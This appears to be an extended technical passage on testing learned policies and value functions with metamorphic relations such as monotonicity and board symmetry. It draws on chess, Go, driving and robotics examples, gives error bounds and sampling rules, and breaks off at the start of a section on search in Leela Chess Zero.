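Monotone policies are common in operations research. *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes* (2017) mentions inventory models, queues, pricing and equipment replacement. A typical replacement policy keeps a machine until its wear passes a threshold. Pokou (2026) explains in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* that one-dimensional problems have a finite set of such switching points, which become curves or surfaces when there are more state variables.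 Where the theory guarantees a single threshold, a tester can raise the wear step by step and check that the policy changes from "keep" to "replace" at most once.

Even then, the tester has to allow for ties. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) states Topkis's theorem for the highest and lowest optimal actions in each state. If "keep" and "replace" are equally good at two neighbouring levels of wear, a policy may replace the less worn machine and keep the more worn one without making an error.

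Tests that require the action to stay the same have a similar weakness. Eniser and colleagues compared their own method with a "don't change decision" rule, which they based on the idea that a decision that succeeds in a harder state would also succeed in the easier one. That is correct, but other decisions may succeed too. A driver who stays in lane in heavy traffic may reasonably change lanes after one of the cars disappears. Eniser and colleagues therefore accept that the rule can report a bug where there is none.

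### Extra material and the right to move

In chess, an extra pawn can make a player's position worse. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a queen on g6, Black has only a king on h8, and it is Black's turn. Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate. Now give Black an extra pawn on a7. Black must move it, and White then checkmates by moving the queen to g7. The extra pawn has lowered Black's optimal value from 0 to −1.

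The possibility of stalemate can affect play many moves earlier, so excluding positions that are already stalemate would not make the relation sound. For example, a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, but they often can if the defender also has a pawn, because the defender then has to move the pawn when the king has no safe move.

Having the turn can also leave a player worse off, although it seems this should never happen. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e7. White wins if Black has to move, because the black king must give way, but the game is a draw if White has to move. Each player would prefer the other to move, a situation called zugzwang.

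Many chess engines nevertheless speed up their search by assuming that moving is better than passing. They let the opponent move twice in a row, and if the position still looks good enough, they stop examining that line. Programmers often turn off this shortcut in endgames, where zugzwang is more common. An assumption can therefore be accurate enough to make an engine stronger and still produce false alarms in a test.

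In both examples, copying fails because chess players may not pass. Black draws by stalemate without the pawn, but has to move when the pawn is there. Go players may pass, which largely removes this problem, but an extra stone can still hurt its owner if it fills a space that the owner's group needs to avoid capture.

### Extra options and information

A single decision-maker who chooses optimally cannot lose by gaining an option, because they can ignore it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this property menu monotonicity and notes that it can fail for agents that choose partly at random. For example, a softmax policy gives every action some probability, with more for better actions. If the only action is worth 1, the agent gets 1. After adding a second action worth 0, a softmax policy with temperature 1 chooses it about 27% of the time, so the average result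 falls to 0.73, although the optimal value is still 1. A value function trained on this agent's results could accurately predict 0.73, and the drop would then show only that the agent plays imperfectly.

Even a rational player can end up worse off after gaining an option if other players respond to it. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to attack a defender who cannot retreat. A fight would leave each side with −5, so the rival stays away and the defender keeps territory worth 10. Now suppose the defender gains a way to retreat. Retreating would leave the defender with 0 and give the rival 5. If attacked, the defender would retreat, since 0 is better than −5. The rival foresees this and attacks, so the new option reduces the defender's result from 10 to 0, even though both sides choose optimally.

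Extra information can do similar harm. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to its owner and 2 to a buyer. If neither side knows which it is, the car is worth 4 on average to the owner and 6 to the buyer, and they trade at the midpoint, 5. Now suppose the owner learns the car's quality, and the buyer knows this but can't check the quality. The buyer won't pay 8 for a car that is worth 6 on average, so an owner with a good car keeps it. The buyer concludes that any car on offer is bad, and the midpoint price falls to 1. The owner ends up with 8 or 1, an average of 4.5, which is less than the 5 from selling without knowing the quality.

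Neither kind of harm can occur in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The player can ignore the new option or information and keep the old strategy, which still guarantees the same result whatever the opponent does. Chess is such a game, but besides adding options, the extra pawn in the stalemate example kept the stalemate rule from ending the game in a draw.

### A checklist for proposed relations

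These checks help decide whether a relation is sound:

1. Identify the quantity that the relation constrains. A relation proved for V* may not hold for the average results of an imperfect policy, even if a value function predicts those results accurately.
2. Write down the copy. For every action in the worse state, name a legal action in the better one that will do at least as well, and treat being unable to move as something that also needs a copy.
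3. Follow the copy to the end. The states must stay in the right order after every later step, under the same random events, and so must the rewards. Look for side effects of the change, such as the weight of added fuel.
4. Ask who else can respond. If other drivers, rivals or buyers adapt to the change, the proof has to include their new behaviour.
5. If the relation concerns actions, check for increasing differences or a weaker condition that is still sufficient, and allow for ties. An ordering of the values is not enough.
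6. Solve small cases exactly and look for exceptions. Chess tablebases cover both the stalemate and the zugzwang examples, which have at most four pieces. One exception refutes the general relation, but a search that finds none does not prove it.

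## What a violation proves, and what it does not

If a relation is sound, every violation proves that at least one output is wrong. A short calculation also gives a minimum size for the error.

### How large the error must be

Suppose two positions have the same true value, c, and a network gives them the values v1 and v2, with v1 the larger. The first value is too high by v1 − c and the second is too low by c − v2. Adding these two errors removes the unknown c:

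(v1 − c) + (c − v2) = v1 − v2

The errors in the two estimates add up to the gap between them, so either the first estimate is too high by at least half the gap or the second is too low by at least that much.

Fluri and colleagues found a chess position without pawns for which turning or reflecting the board changed Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the player's winning chances by 69 percentage points. At least one of the two estimates is therefore off by 34.5 points or more. Under perfect play the bound doubles, because the true chance of winning is either 0 or 100%. If it is 0, the higher estimate is at least 69 points too high, and if it is 100%, the lower estimate is at least 69 points too low. The 34.5-point bound is still useful because it applies to any target that is the same for both positions, such as the average result of games between strong players.

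The derivation for monotonicity is almost the same. Let t be at least as good as s, so that V*(t) ≥ V*(s), and suppose the network nevertheless gives s the higher value. Then

[v(s) − V*(s)] + [V*(t) − v(t)] ≥ v(s) − v(t)

Either v(s) is too high or v(t) is too low, again by at least half the gap. In the earlier World Cup example, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Either the first forecast is at least 5 points too high or the second is at least 5 points too low. The errors may be much larger. If the correct chances were 10% and 80%, both forecasts would be off by 40 points.

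The *violation gap* is how far the difference between two outputs falls outside what the relation allows. If an approximate symmetry lets two true values differ by up to 0.2 and the estimates differ by 0.5, the violation gap is 0.3, so at least one estimate is off by 0.15 or more. If the relation requires t to be better than s by at least D, the violation gap is v(s) + D − v(t).

### Which output is wrong

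The half-gap bound does not show which estimate is wrong. Comparing more versions of a position can suggest which one is, but cannot prove it. If a Go network returns about 0.6 for seven of a position's eight rotations and reflections, and 0.1 for the eighth, the eighth looks wrong, but the other seven could all be wrong in the same way.

A stronger engine can help show which evaluation is wrong. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two meaningless stones to Go positions and looked for large changes in the engines' outputs. They judged these changes against KataGo, the strongest of the four engines they tested, running 800 simulations per position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tested engine's value for the original position had to be within 0.15 of KataGo's, and its value for the altered position had to differ from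 KataGo's by at least 0.5. KataGo's own value could change by no more than 0.1. If KataGo is right, these conditions place the error in the tested engine's evaluation of the altered position. Because the extra stones might mislead KataGo too, they also made its search consider the move it had preferred in the original position.

For the strongest available system there may be no better judge. When the test compares a policy's results instead of value estimates, however, the faulty state can be identified without one. Eniser and colleagues prove this for relaxations, which are changed states that are at least as easy as the original. Let P(s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, and let P*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. Suppose t relaxes s, but the policy fails more often from t. Then

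P(t) > P(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

A violation means that P(t) > P(s). No policy can do better than the best one, so P(s) ≥ P*(s), and t is at least as easy as s, so P*(s) ≥ P*(t). Together these give P(t) > P*(t), so the policy fails more often than necessary in the easier state. If it crashes 10% of the time in heavy traffic and 30% of the time in light traffic, its crash rate in light traffic could be at least 20 percentage points lower. The violation therefore shows an error of at least the whole gap in the easier state, rather than at least half the gap in one state or the other.

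This works because a policy's true average result cannot be better than optimal, whereas an estimate can be too high or too low. The policy's result from s therefore limits how bad the optimum from t can be. The comparison gives no evidence about whether the policy also drives badly in heavy traffic.

Actual results can also locate some errors in value functions. If a policy earns 0.9 on average from s, and t is at least as good, then V*(t) is at least 0.9, so a network that outputs 0.6 for t is at least 0.3 too low. A chess engine's win against itself gives no such bound, because the losing side may have made mistakes.

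Eniser and colleagues also compare single runs that share a random seed. If the run from s succeeds and the run from t fails, the failure was avoidable under that seed, but this is weaker evidence of a bad decision. A driver may sensibly choose a lane that is clear in nine simulations out of ten and crash in the tenth. Still, in their moon-landing game, 98% of the failures that the single-run test reported also met the stricter definition, which uses failure probabilities estimated from 50 runs.

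None of these comparisons shows which decision during the run caused the failure. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes a way to investigate this by restarting a driving simulation shortly before the crash with a modified planner. If the modified planner avoids the crash, the failure was still avoidable at that point. If not, the mistake may have happened earlier, but restarting much earlier can change the whole course of the run.

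### When the policy does better, but not by enough

A dominance function D(s, t) gives a proven minimum for how much less the cheapest plan costs from t than from s. A tester can use it to find errors even when the policy does better from t, the easier state. Suppose D(s, t) = 3 and the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 12 from s and 10 from t. The cheapest plan from s costs at most 12, so the cheapest plan from t costs at most 12 − 3 = 9. The policy's plan from t therefore costs at least 1 more than necessary.

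*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* proves the general criterion. If c(s) and c(t) are the costs of the policy's plans, t is a bug whenever

c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t)

The saving here is 2, less than the required 3. The shortfall, D(s, t) − [c(s) − c(t)], is a lower bound on the avoidable cost from t. If the policy never reaches the goal from t, its cost there is infinite, and any successful plan from s proves that the failure was avoidable, as long as D(s, t) is not −∞.

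The plan from s does not have to come from the policy under test. If a search program later finds a plan of cost 11 from s, the limit for t falls to 8 and the avoidable cost rises to at least 2. The method in the paper stores the lowest known limit for each state and uses each improvement to tighten the limits for other states. A new result can therefore reveal an error at a state that the tester had already examined without finding one.

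### Checking the test itself

These proofs assume that the relation is sound and that the test program implements it correctly. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that a violation can also arise because a relation does not apply to the test data, and that testers currently have to sort out such cases by hand. The mirrored chess positions with castling rights are an example. Test programs also contain bugs. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written entirely by AI, 12 of the recorded defects were in the tests.

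### Differences that cost nothing

A test that requires matching actions can fail an optimal policy when several actions are equally good. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) states that a symmetric decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and equivariant, but some such processes have no deterministic equivariant policy.

The column of cells with a reward at both ends is such a problem. In the middle cell, s2, a deterministic equivariant policy would need an action that stays the same when "up" and "down" swap, and no action does. A policy can preserve the symmetry only by choosing up or down with equal probability. A policy that always steps up from s2 is just as good, but it fails the test.

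Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, describe the same difficulty for a four-legged robot standing still. If its posture is symmetric, a perfectly symmetric policy cannot lift the right front foot without also lifting the matching feet. A symmetry test applied here would penalize the robot for starting to walk.

Lan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a changed move as an error only if the judge's value for the position drops by at least a set amount, such as 0.5, when the engine plays it.

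A value error can also leave the decision unchanged. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) analyses this with the *action gap*, which for two actions is the difference between their values. In the original column, with a reward only at the bottom, stepping down from s2 is worth 0.9 and stepping up is worth 0.729, so the gap is 0.171. If each estimate is off by less than half the gap, "down" still has the higher estimate. Larger errors can also be harmless if they affect both actions equally. A network that returned 0.62 and 0.45 would be about 0.28 too low for each action but would still rank "down" higher.

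When the action gap is tiny, an error can easily change the choice, but the wrong choice is only slightly worse. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that errors do damage mainly when the gap and the error are similar in size and neither is small. It adds that errors can spread between states during learning, until a clearly worse action looks best. So a large violation in a value function is a reason to check the decisions that depend on it, but does not prove that any of them is bad. The error matters directly if someone uses the estimated value itself, for example to decide whether to accept a draw.

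### Accurate predictions of imperfect play

Many value functions learn to predict a policy's return, which may differ from V*. Suppose the policy in the column with two rewards always steps down. Its return is 1 from s3 but only 0.81 from s1, because from s1 it walks past the middle to the far end. A value function that outputs these two numbers predicts the policy's return perfectly but fails the symmetry test by 0.19. It is wrong only as an estimate of V*, which is 1 for both cells. The policy is what needs correcting, because it should step up from s1.

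Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, prove that if a policy is equivariant, the values of its own play are invariant. If those values differ between matching states, the policy must therefore treat the states differently. Nor can the difference be a harmless tie. Writing V^π for the value of the policy's own play, we have

V^π(s1) < V^π(s3) ≤ V*(s3) = V*(s1)

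so the policy does worse from s1 than it could. This is the same argument that identified the easier road as the faulty one. A violation therefore means that the network mispredicts its own play, or that the play itself is worse than necessary from the state with the lower result. Running the policy from both states can show which. In chess and Go, where an engine plays both sides, different results for matching positions prove that someone played imperfectly, but the mistake could be either player's, in either position.

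Mittal and colleagues found that after ordinary training, a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal usually learned to climb a box in only one direction. If it started facing the other way, it turned round, climbed and turned again. Its average reward was 15.5, but the averages for equivalent goals differed by up to 1.0. A value function that predicted these rewards exactly would fail the symmetry test by the same amount.

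Chess engines' values also depend on what they are meant to predict. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes a drawn game from a computer championship in which Stockfish evaluated the position as 0.0 from move 22 on, while Leela gave both sides solid winning chances up to move 50. If the position was a draw under perfect play, neither side had a true chance of winning, but Leela's numbers could still have been reasonable forecasts for players who make mistakes.

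A later version of Leela can adjust its forecasts to the players' ratings (Lc0, 2023). If the tester tells it that White is the stronger player and then swaps the colours on the board without swapping the ratings, the two forecasts should differ, because the stronger player has a different set of pieces in each position. Fluri and colleagues tested an earlier version, so this setting does not explain their results.

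### Random outputs

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so two samples may disagree even if the rewording had no effect. The half-gap bound still applies to the two answers, and at least one of them is wrong. To find out whether the rewording caused the disagreement, the tester also has to repeat the original question. Fluri and colleagues asked identical forecasting questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations (those larger than 0.2) in their paraphrasing test.

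Comparisons of failure rates need the same care, because the proof about relaxations applies to true probabilities, not estimates. If a policy fails 20% of the time from each of two states, then in 50 runs from each, it will fail less often from the harder state about 45% of the time. Eniser and colleagues allow up to 500 comparisons for each state they examine and report a bug as soon as one harder state has a lower estimated failure rate. When failures depend on chance, some of these reports could be noise.

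### What a passed test leaves open

A value function that returns 0 for every chess position is useless, like the forecaster that always answers 50%, but it passes every colour-swap and rotation test. It also passes the forced-move test, which requires the value to change sign, because −0 is 0. It passes every monotonicity test that allows equal outputs, but would fail one that requires one value to be strictly higher than the other. Useless policies can pass too. For example, a driving policy that crashes on every road passes a test that requires it to do no worse on easier roads.

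Less extreme mistakes can also go undetected by these tests. Suppose an engine overrates bishops by the same amount for both players. Swapping the colours or rotating the board preserves the mistake, so the outputs agree. The same can happen in ordinary software. One of TinyMonOS's tests kept passing although a multiplication instruction was broken, because the test used the same wrong formula to write to arrays and to read from them.

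The algebra shows exactly what an invariance test misses. Let m be the average of two estimates and d half the gap between them. If both positions have the true value c, the errors are

(m − c) + d and (m − c) − d

The test measures d, half the gap between the two estimates, but gives no information about m − c, the error they share. The larger of the two errors has size |m − c| + d, so it equals d only if the shared error is zero. For example, if the estimates are 0.62 and 0.20 and the position is a draw, with a true value of 0, then d is 0.21, the shared error is 0.41 and the larger error is 0.62.

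Fluri and colleagues make the same point about chess engines, noting that a weaker engine can "fail consistently".

How much a pass proves depends on the relation and on where the tester checks it. Bellman's equation, for example, relates the values of neighbouring states. With a discount factor below 1, a value function that satisfies it in every state must equal V*, but satisfying it in a sample of states can prove almost nothing. In chess, the function that always returns 0 satisfies the undiscounted equation in every unfinished position except those where the player to move can give checkmate at once. A tester could check thousands of ordinary middlegame positions without finding an error.

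## How violations are searched for and measured

A tester can find errors only in the states they try. How serious those errors look also depends on how the tester measures the gap between two outputs and summarizes the gaps from many pairs.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chess engine gives the same value to a position and its left-right mirror image. The tester first chooses source states, the unaltered positions the test starts from. One position from each of 1,000 tournament games would show how often the engine gives the two different values in ordinary play. Randomly generated positions cover more unusual cases, but many of them could never arise in a game.

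The tester then mirrors each position and checks that the relation applies, which rules out positions with castling rights. It is best to remove these before looking at the engine's outputs, so the results can't influence which pairs count. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, also checked their transformations of electricity grids with a conventional solver. They excluded one combination of grid and transformation because the solver's optimal cost changed by about seven parts in a billion, above their limit of one part in a billion.

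Next, the tester runs the engine on both positions with the same settings. Running it twice on the original position as well shows how much of any difference is random. For the mirror test, the violation gap is |v(s) − v(gs)|, where gs is the mirrored position. For a monotonicity test in which t should be at least as good as s, it is

max(0, v(s) − v(t))

The maximum matters when the tester averages the gaps. Without it, pairs in which t correctly scores higher would cancel out real violations.

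When a system has several kinds of output, a test must also specify how to combine their differences into one measure. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, whose networks predict voltages, generated power and other quantities, divide the average difference for each kind of output by a tolerance and take the largest result. This prevents small differences in other outputs from masking a large difference in voltage.

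The tolerance is the largest gap the tester lets pass. For an exact symmetry, it only has to cover rounding and any randomness in the engine. With a larger tolerance, the tester also ignores small errors, which may be sensible, but they are still errors. Because the choice of tolerance affects the results, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair repeated their analysis with tolerances ten times tighter and ten times looser.

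Finally, summarizing the gaps by their average alone can mislead. Suppose one engine has a gap of 0.02 on all 1,000 pairs, while another has no gap on 980 pairs and a gap of 1 on the other 20. Both average 0.02, but by the half-gap bound, the second engine is sometimes wrong by at least 0.5. The 99th percentile, the gap that 99% of pairs do not exceed, is 0.02 for the first engine and 1 for the second. The largest gap is also worth reporting, but it tends to grow with the number of pairs, so it is comparable between engines only if both were tested on the same number.

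### How many pairs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a fraction p of all the pairs that the tester might draw are violations. The chance that n independent pairs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 20 / [−ln(1 − p)] ≈ 3/p

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. A violation that affects one pair in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 pairs to find with 95% confidence. With 1,000 pairs, the chance is only 63%.

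When the tester finds no violations in n pairs, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of n pairs would contain no violations.

Finding no violations in 3,000 pairs is still compatible with a violation rate of 0.1%. At AlphaZero's search speed of about 80,000 positions a second, that rate would mean about 80 violations a second if the positions in its search resembled the sample. The bound applies only to the kind of states that the tester sampled, and the positions in the search might be different.

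### Several versions of one state

A Go position has seven other rotations and reflections, so 100 positions provide 700 comparisons with the originals. These comparisons may not be independent, because if the network handles a position poorly, several of its versions may well fail together. If all 700 comparisons pass and are treated as independent, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/700, or about 0.4%. In the extreme case, where a position's seven comparisons either all pass or all fail, the sample contains only 100 independent results and the bound rises to 3%.

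Taking many pairs from the same position also lowers the chance of finding a violation. Suppose the network fails every comparison on 2% of positions and none on the rest. Under the 3/p rule, 150 independent pairs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If a tester instead draws 154 pairs from only 22 positions, the chance is 36%.

Testers should count source states instead of pairs and report the share of states with at least one violation. In one experiment, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair made 117 comparisons per electricity grid but counted only the three source scenarios as independent. Testers should also avoid taking many positions from the same game, since neighbouring positions share most of their features.

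### How well violations of monotonicity can hide

The 3/p rule doesn't show how small p might be. A system could break monotonicity in a large part of its input space and still pass on almost every pair the tester draws. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few queries are enough to detect such a system.

Suppose a driving policy decides whether to overtake using n yes-or-no facts, such as whether the next lane is clear or the road is dry, and a "yes" can only favour overtaking. The policy is monotone if changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns a decision to overtake into a decision to stay. Its distance from monotonicity, δ, is the smallest share of the 2ⁿ possible inputs whose decisions would have to change to make it monotone.

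The simplest test, called the edge tester, picks a random input, flips one random fact and compares the two decisions. The name comes from treating the inputs as corners of an n-dimensional cube, where each edge joins two inputs that differ in one fact. *Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues) showed that a number of queries proportional to n/ε is enough to detect any function more than ε away from monotonicity. *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, 2016) proves that if a function's distance from monotonicity is δ, a single random edge reveals a violation with probability at least δ/n.

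The proof repairs the policy one fact at a time. For the first fact, take every pair of inputs that differ only in that fact, and swap the two decisions wherever they violate monotonicity. Then do the same for the second fact, and so on. A swap might be expected to create new violations for other facts, but Goldreich checks the possible cases and shows that the number of violating edges for each other fact never rises. If the policy starts with V violating edges, the repair therefore needs at most V swaps, which change at most 2V decisions. This gives

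δ ≤ 2V/2ⁿ

The cube has n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, so the chance that a random edge is violating is V/(n · 2ⁿ⁻¹), which is at least δ/n. By the 3/p rule, 3n/δ random edges give a 95% chance of finding a violation. With 100 facts and δ = 0.1, that is 3,000 edges.

Some policies are this hard to catch with single flips. Suppose a policy depends only on the first fact, whether the lane is clear, and overtakes exactly when it is not. Half of its decisions would have to change to make it monotone, so δ = 0.5, but only one edge in n involves that fact. With 100 facts, each pair the edge tester checks has a 1% chance of revealing a violation. Changing ten facts from "no" to "yes" at once raises this to about 10%, because the change is more likely to include the first fact.

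Larger changes can miss violations that smaller ones find. If a policy overtakes whenever the number of "yes" answers is odd, flipping one fact reveals a violation about half the time, but flipping ten never does because the number stays odd or stays even. The best-understood tester therefore mixes changes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more facts. In a traffic test, this would mean sometimes removing one car and sometimes several.

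The mixed tester needs √n queries, up to slowly growing factors, for a fixed distance from monotonicity, while the analysis of the edge tester gives n. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better in the worst case, even if it uses earlier answers to choose each new query. *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, 2024) gives a tester for functions with real-valued inputs and outputs, which are closer to a learned value function. This tester's number of queries also grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, but the tester requires a known limit on how steeply the function can change.

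These guarantees weight all inputs equally. A policy whose only mistakes occur in a few dangerous situations is therefore very close to monotone by this measure, and a tester could easily miss those mistakes.

### Guided search

A guided search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. A fuzzer randomly changes earlier inputs and keeps the new versions that lead to something new, such as an unfamiliar sequence of states. Eniser and colleagues use a fuzzer, π-fuzz, to collect states for their tests. A genetic search ranks a population of states by a score such as the violation gap, then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next generation. This works well when states with a large gap tend to have neighbours with a fairly large gap, but an isolated violation is hard to find because the scores of nearby states don't guide the search towards it.

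In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) guide the choice of relation instead. Their program uses the features of a source case to pick the relation that seems most likely to expose a fault. It learns from the outcome, but still tries the other relations occasionally in case they work better than expected. They used it on systems that classify images and detect objects.

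Guided searches can find more violations for the same effort, but they cannot measure how common violations are. A genetic search might find violations in half the states it visits even if the rate among ordinary states is tiny. If a guided search finds nothing, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because its states aren't drawn independently from a fixed population. A tester who wants to measure the rate needs a separate random sample.

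| Method | What a violation adds | What finding none establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An estimate of how often violations occur | An upper bound on their rate among similar states |
| Fuzzing or genetic search | Often a larger or more unusual example | No bound on the rate |
| Formal verification | An example that random sampling might never reach | Proof for the whole region, if the solver finishes |

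### Checking every pair at once

Formal verification can cover infinitely many input pairs because it uses the network's weights, not only its outputs. It is most practical for networks built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both cases are linear, so a solver can represent the whole network as linear equations with a choice between the two cases at each unit.

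To verify a property that relates two inputs, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) joins two copies of the network into one. A solver then searches for a pair of related inputs whose outputs violate the property. One common method, branch and bound, calculates limits on the outputs over a region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to rule out a violation, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. Some solvers can also search for the largest violation, which the training method in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) requires.

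The difficulty is the number of choices. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking the monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof translates a logical formula into a network g. If no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, g returns 0 for every input z. If some assignment does, g returns 1 for at least one input. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and forms the network

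ReLU(g(z) − t)

If g is always 0, the output is 0 for every t, so the network is monotone. If g(z) = 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Deciding whether the network is monotone is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. With 30 variables and only one solution, a tester who drew each coordinate of z at random between 0 and 1 would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the violation.

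Real networks can be much easier than this. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, verified small policies for video streaming, mobile networks and internet traffic. The streaming policy picks one of six video qualities. They required that the chosen quality not drop by three or more levels when the measured network speed rises slightly. This rules out six pairs of choices, such as the highest quality at the lower speed and the lowest quality at the higher one. They used solvers to check each pair, giving each solver 600 seconds to prove that the policy could never produce the pair or to find an example where it did.

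The solvers settled most questions when Zangooei and colleagues limited each input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but timed out more often on the full range. Even the 80% limit covers only about 1.4% (0.8¹⁹) of the possible input combinations, because 19 of the policy's 25 inputs vary. The other six describe the available video qualities and stay fixed.

The solvers left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for a policy with 27,142 parameters than for one with 103,174, although the two earned almost the same reward during training. Further training sometimes introduced violations that the solvers had previously ruled out, so developers have to repeat the verification whenever the weights change.

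Zangooei and colleagues also checked whether small input changes could cause large changes in behaviour. In one mobile-network policy, the solvers found a case that random testing could easily have missed. In a lightly loaded state, changing the inputs by 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 resource units to 29, out of a possible 30.

Verification does not establish that the relation is sound. Zangooei and colleagues accept that some counterexamples may show desirable behaviour, in which case the tester should narrow the relation.

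### Testing the test on damaged networks

A test that never reports a violation may have a tolerance too loose to detect anything. Mutation testing measures this by adding faults to copies of a system and counting how many of the faulty copies the test catches. *MDPMORPH*, a 2025 framework by Li, Zheng and colleagues, used mutation testing to evaluate nine relations for learned policies.

Three of the relations require a small change to the starting state to have little effect on the first action, and three more require it to have little effect on the final states. The change can be random noise, a constant shift or a rescaling. Another two require repeated runs from the same start to produce similar states and similar rewards. The last requires a longer run to collect more reward than a shorter one.

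Li and colleagues trained agents for three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. They damaged each agent's network in eight ways, such as adding noise to its weights, blocking a neuron or disabling a layer. For each task, they used 80 damaged networks to help set the tolerances and another 80 to evaluate the relations. A relation counted as detecting a damaged network if at least one of 100 test cases failed.

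| Task | Original agent's success rate | Median success rate after damage | Mean detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 95% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Spacecraft landing | 96% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Walking | 90% | 0% | 0.87 |

The detection rates are averages over the nine relations. Together, the relations caught all 240 damaged networks, but seven networks failed only one relation, so using several helped. Most of the damage was severe, however. At least half of the damaged pole-balancing and walking agents never completed their task, which a tester could have noticed without comparing any pairs. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the relations can detect subtle faults.

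The way Li and colleagues set the tolerances limits the test further. They start each tolerance at zero and raise it whenever the original agent violates the relation, until the agent passes. If a fault makes that agent's steering jump by 0.4 after a tiny change in position, the procedure raises the tolerance above 0.4. Because these tolerances cannot reveal faults that the original agent already had, Li and colleagues recommend them only for regression testing, which checks whether later versions of an agent have become worse.

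The pole-balancing task has only two actions, pushing left and pushing right, so a test can't allow for small differences between actions. Li and colleagues instead require exactly the same action after a change of up to 0.02 in the starting state. Their original agent passed in every sampled case, but a good policy can fail. If everything else is centred and still, it makes sense to push left when the pole leans slightly left and right when it leans slightly right. Moving the pole from 0.01 on one side to 0.01 on the other should then reverse the action, even though the change is within the 0.02 limit.

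Li and colleagues assume that small changes in the state have a limited effect on the next state and the reward, but the best action can still switch at a boundary. Suppose a shift of size ε changes the true value of each action by at most Lε, for some constant L. The gap in value between the best action and the next best can then shrink by at most 2Lε, so requiring the same action is sound only where the tester can show that the gap exceeds 2Lε. Closer to the boundary, choosing the other action loses at most 2Lε in value.

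## Tests of chess and Go systems

Chess suits these tests well because its symmetries are exact and large databases of master games are available. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used both to test Leela Chess Zero.

### How often Leela's evaluations disagree

Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for the colour-swap, forced-move and recommended-move checks. Rotations and reflections require positions without pawns or castling rights. Such positions are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 at random, giving both players the same four pieces. These positions have eight pieces, one more than complete tablebases cover.

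Leela searched 400 nodes (positions in its search tree) for each evaluation and scored each position from −1 to 1. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of positions. The percentages were rounded, so the small counts are approximate.

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 40,400 | 1,200 | 180 | 40 |
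| Recommended move | 400,000 | 78,000 | 800 | 120 | 40 |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 25,200 | 200 | 40 | under 40 |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 1,600 | 40 | under 40 | 0 |

Rotating or reflecting the board produced a gap above 0.5, more than a quarter of the whole scale, in 0.09% of the generated positions. Swapping the colours produced a gap that large in less than 0.01% of the master positions.

These two rates are not directly comparable. For each generated board, Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest gap across seven rotations and reflections. If each failing board failed only one of the seven, the failure rate per comparison would be about 0.013%. The generated boards also look unlike positions from the games Leela learned from. The colour swap is an easy test for networks modelled on AlphaZero, because they receive the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and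 its colour-swapped version are nearly identical inputs.

The recommended-move check can also fail because the recommended move is bad. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. The second estimate may well have been right, and the mistake was the recommendation, which could have lost Black a real game.

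### What more search fixes

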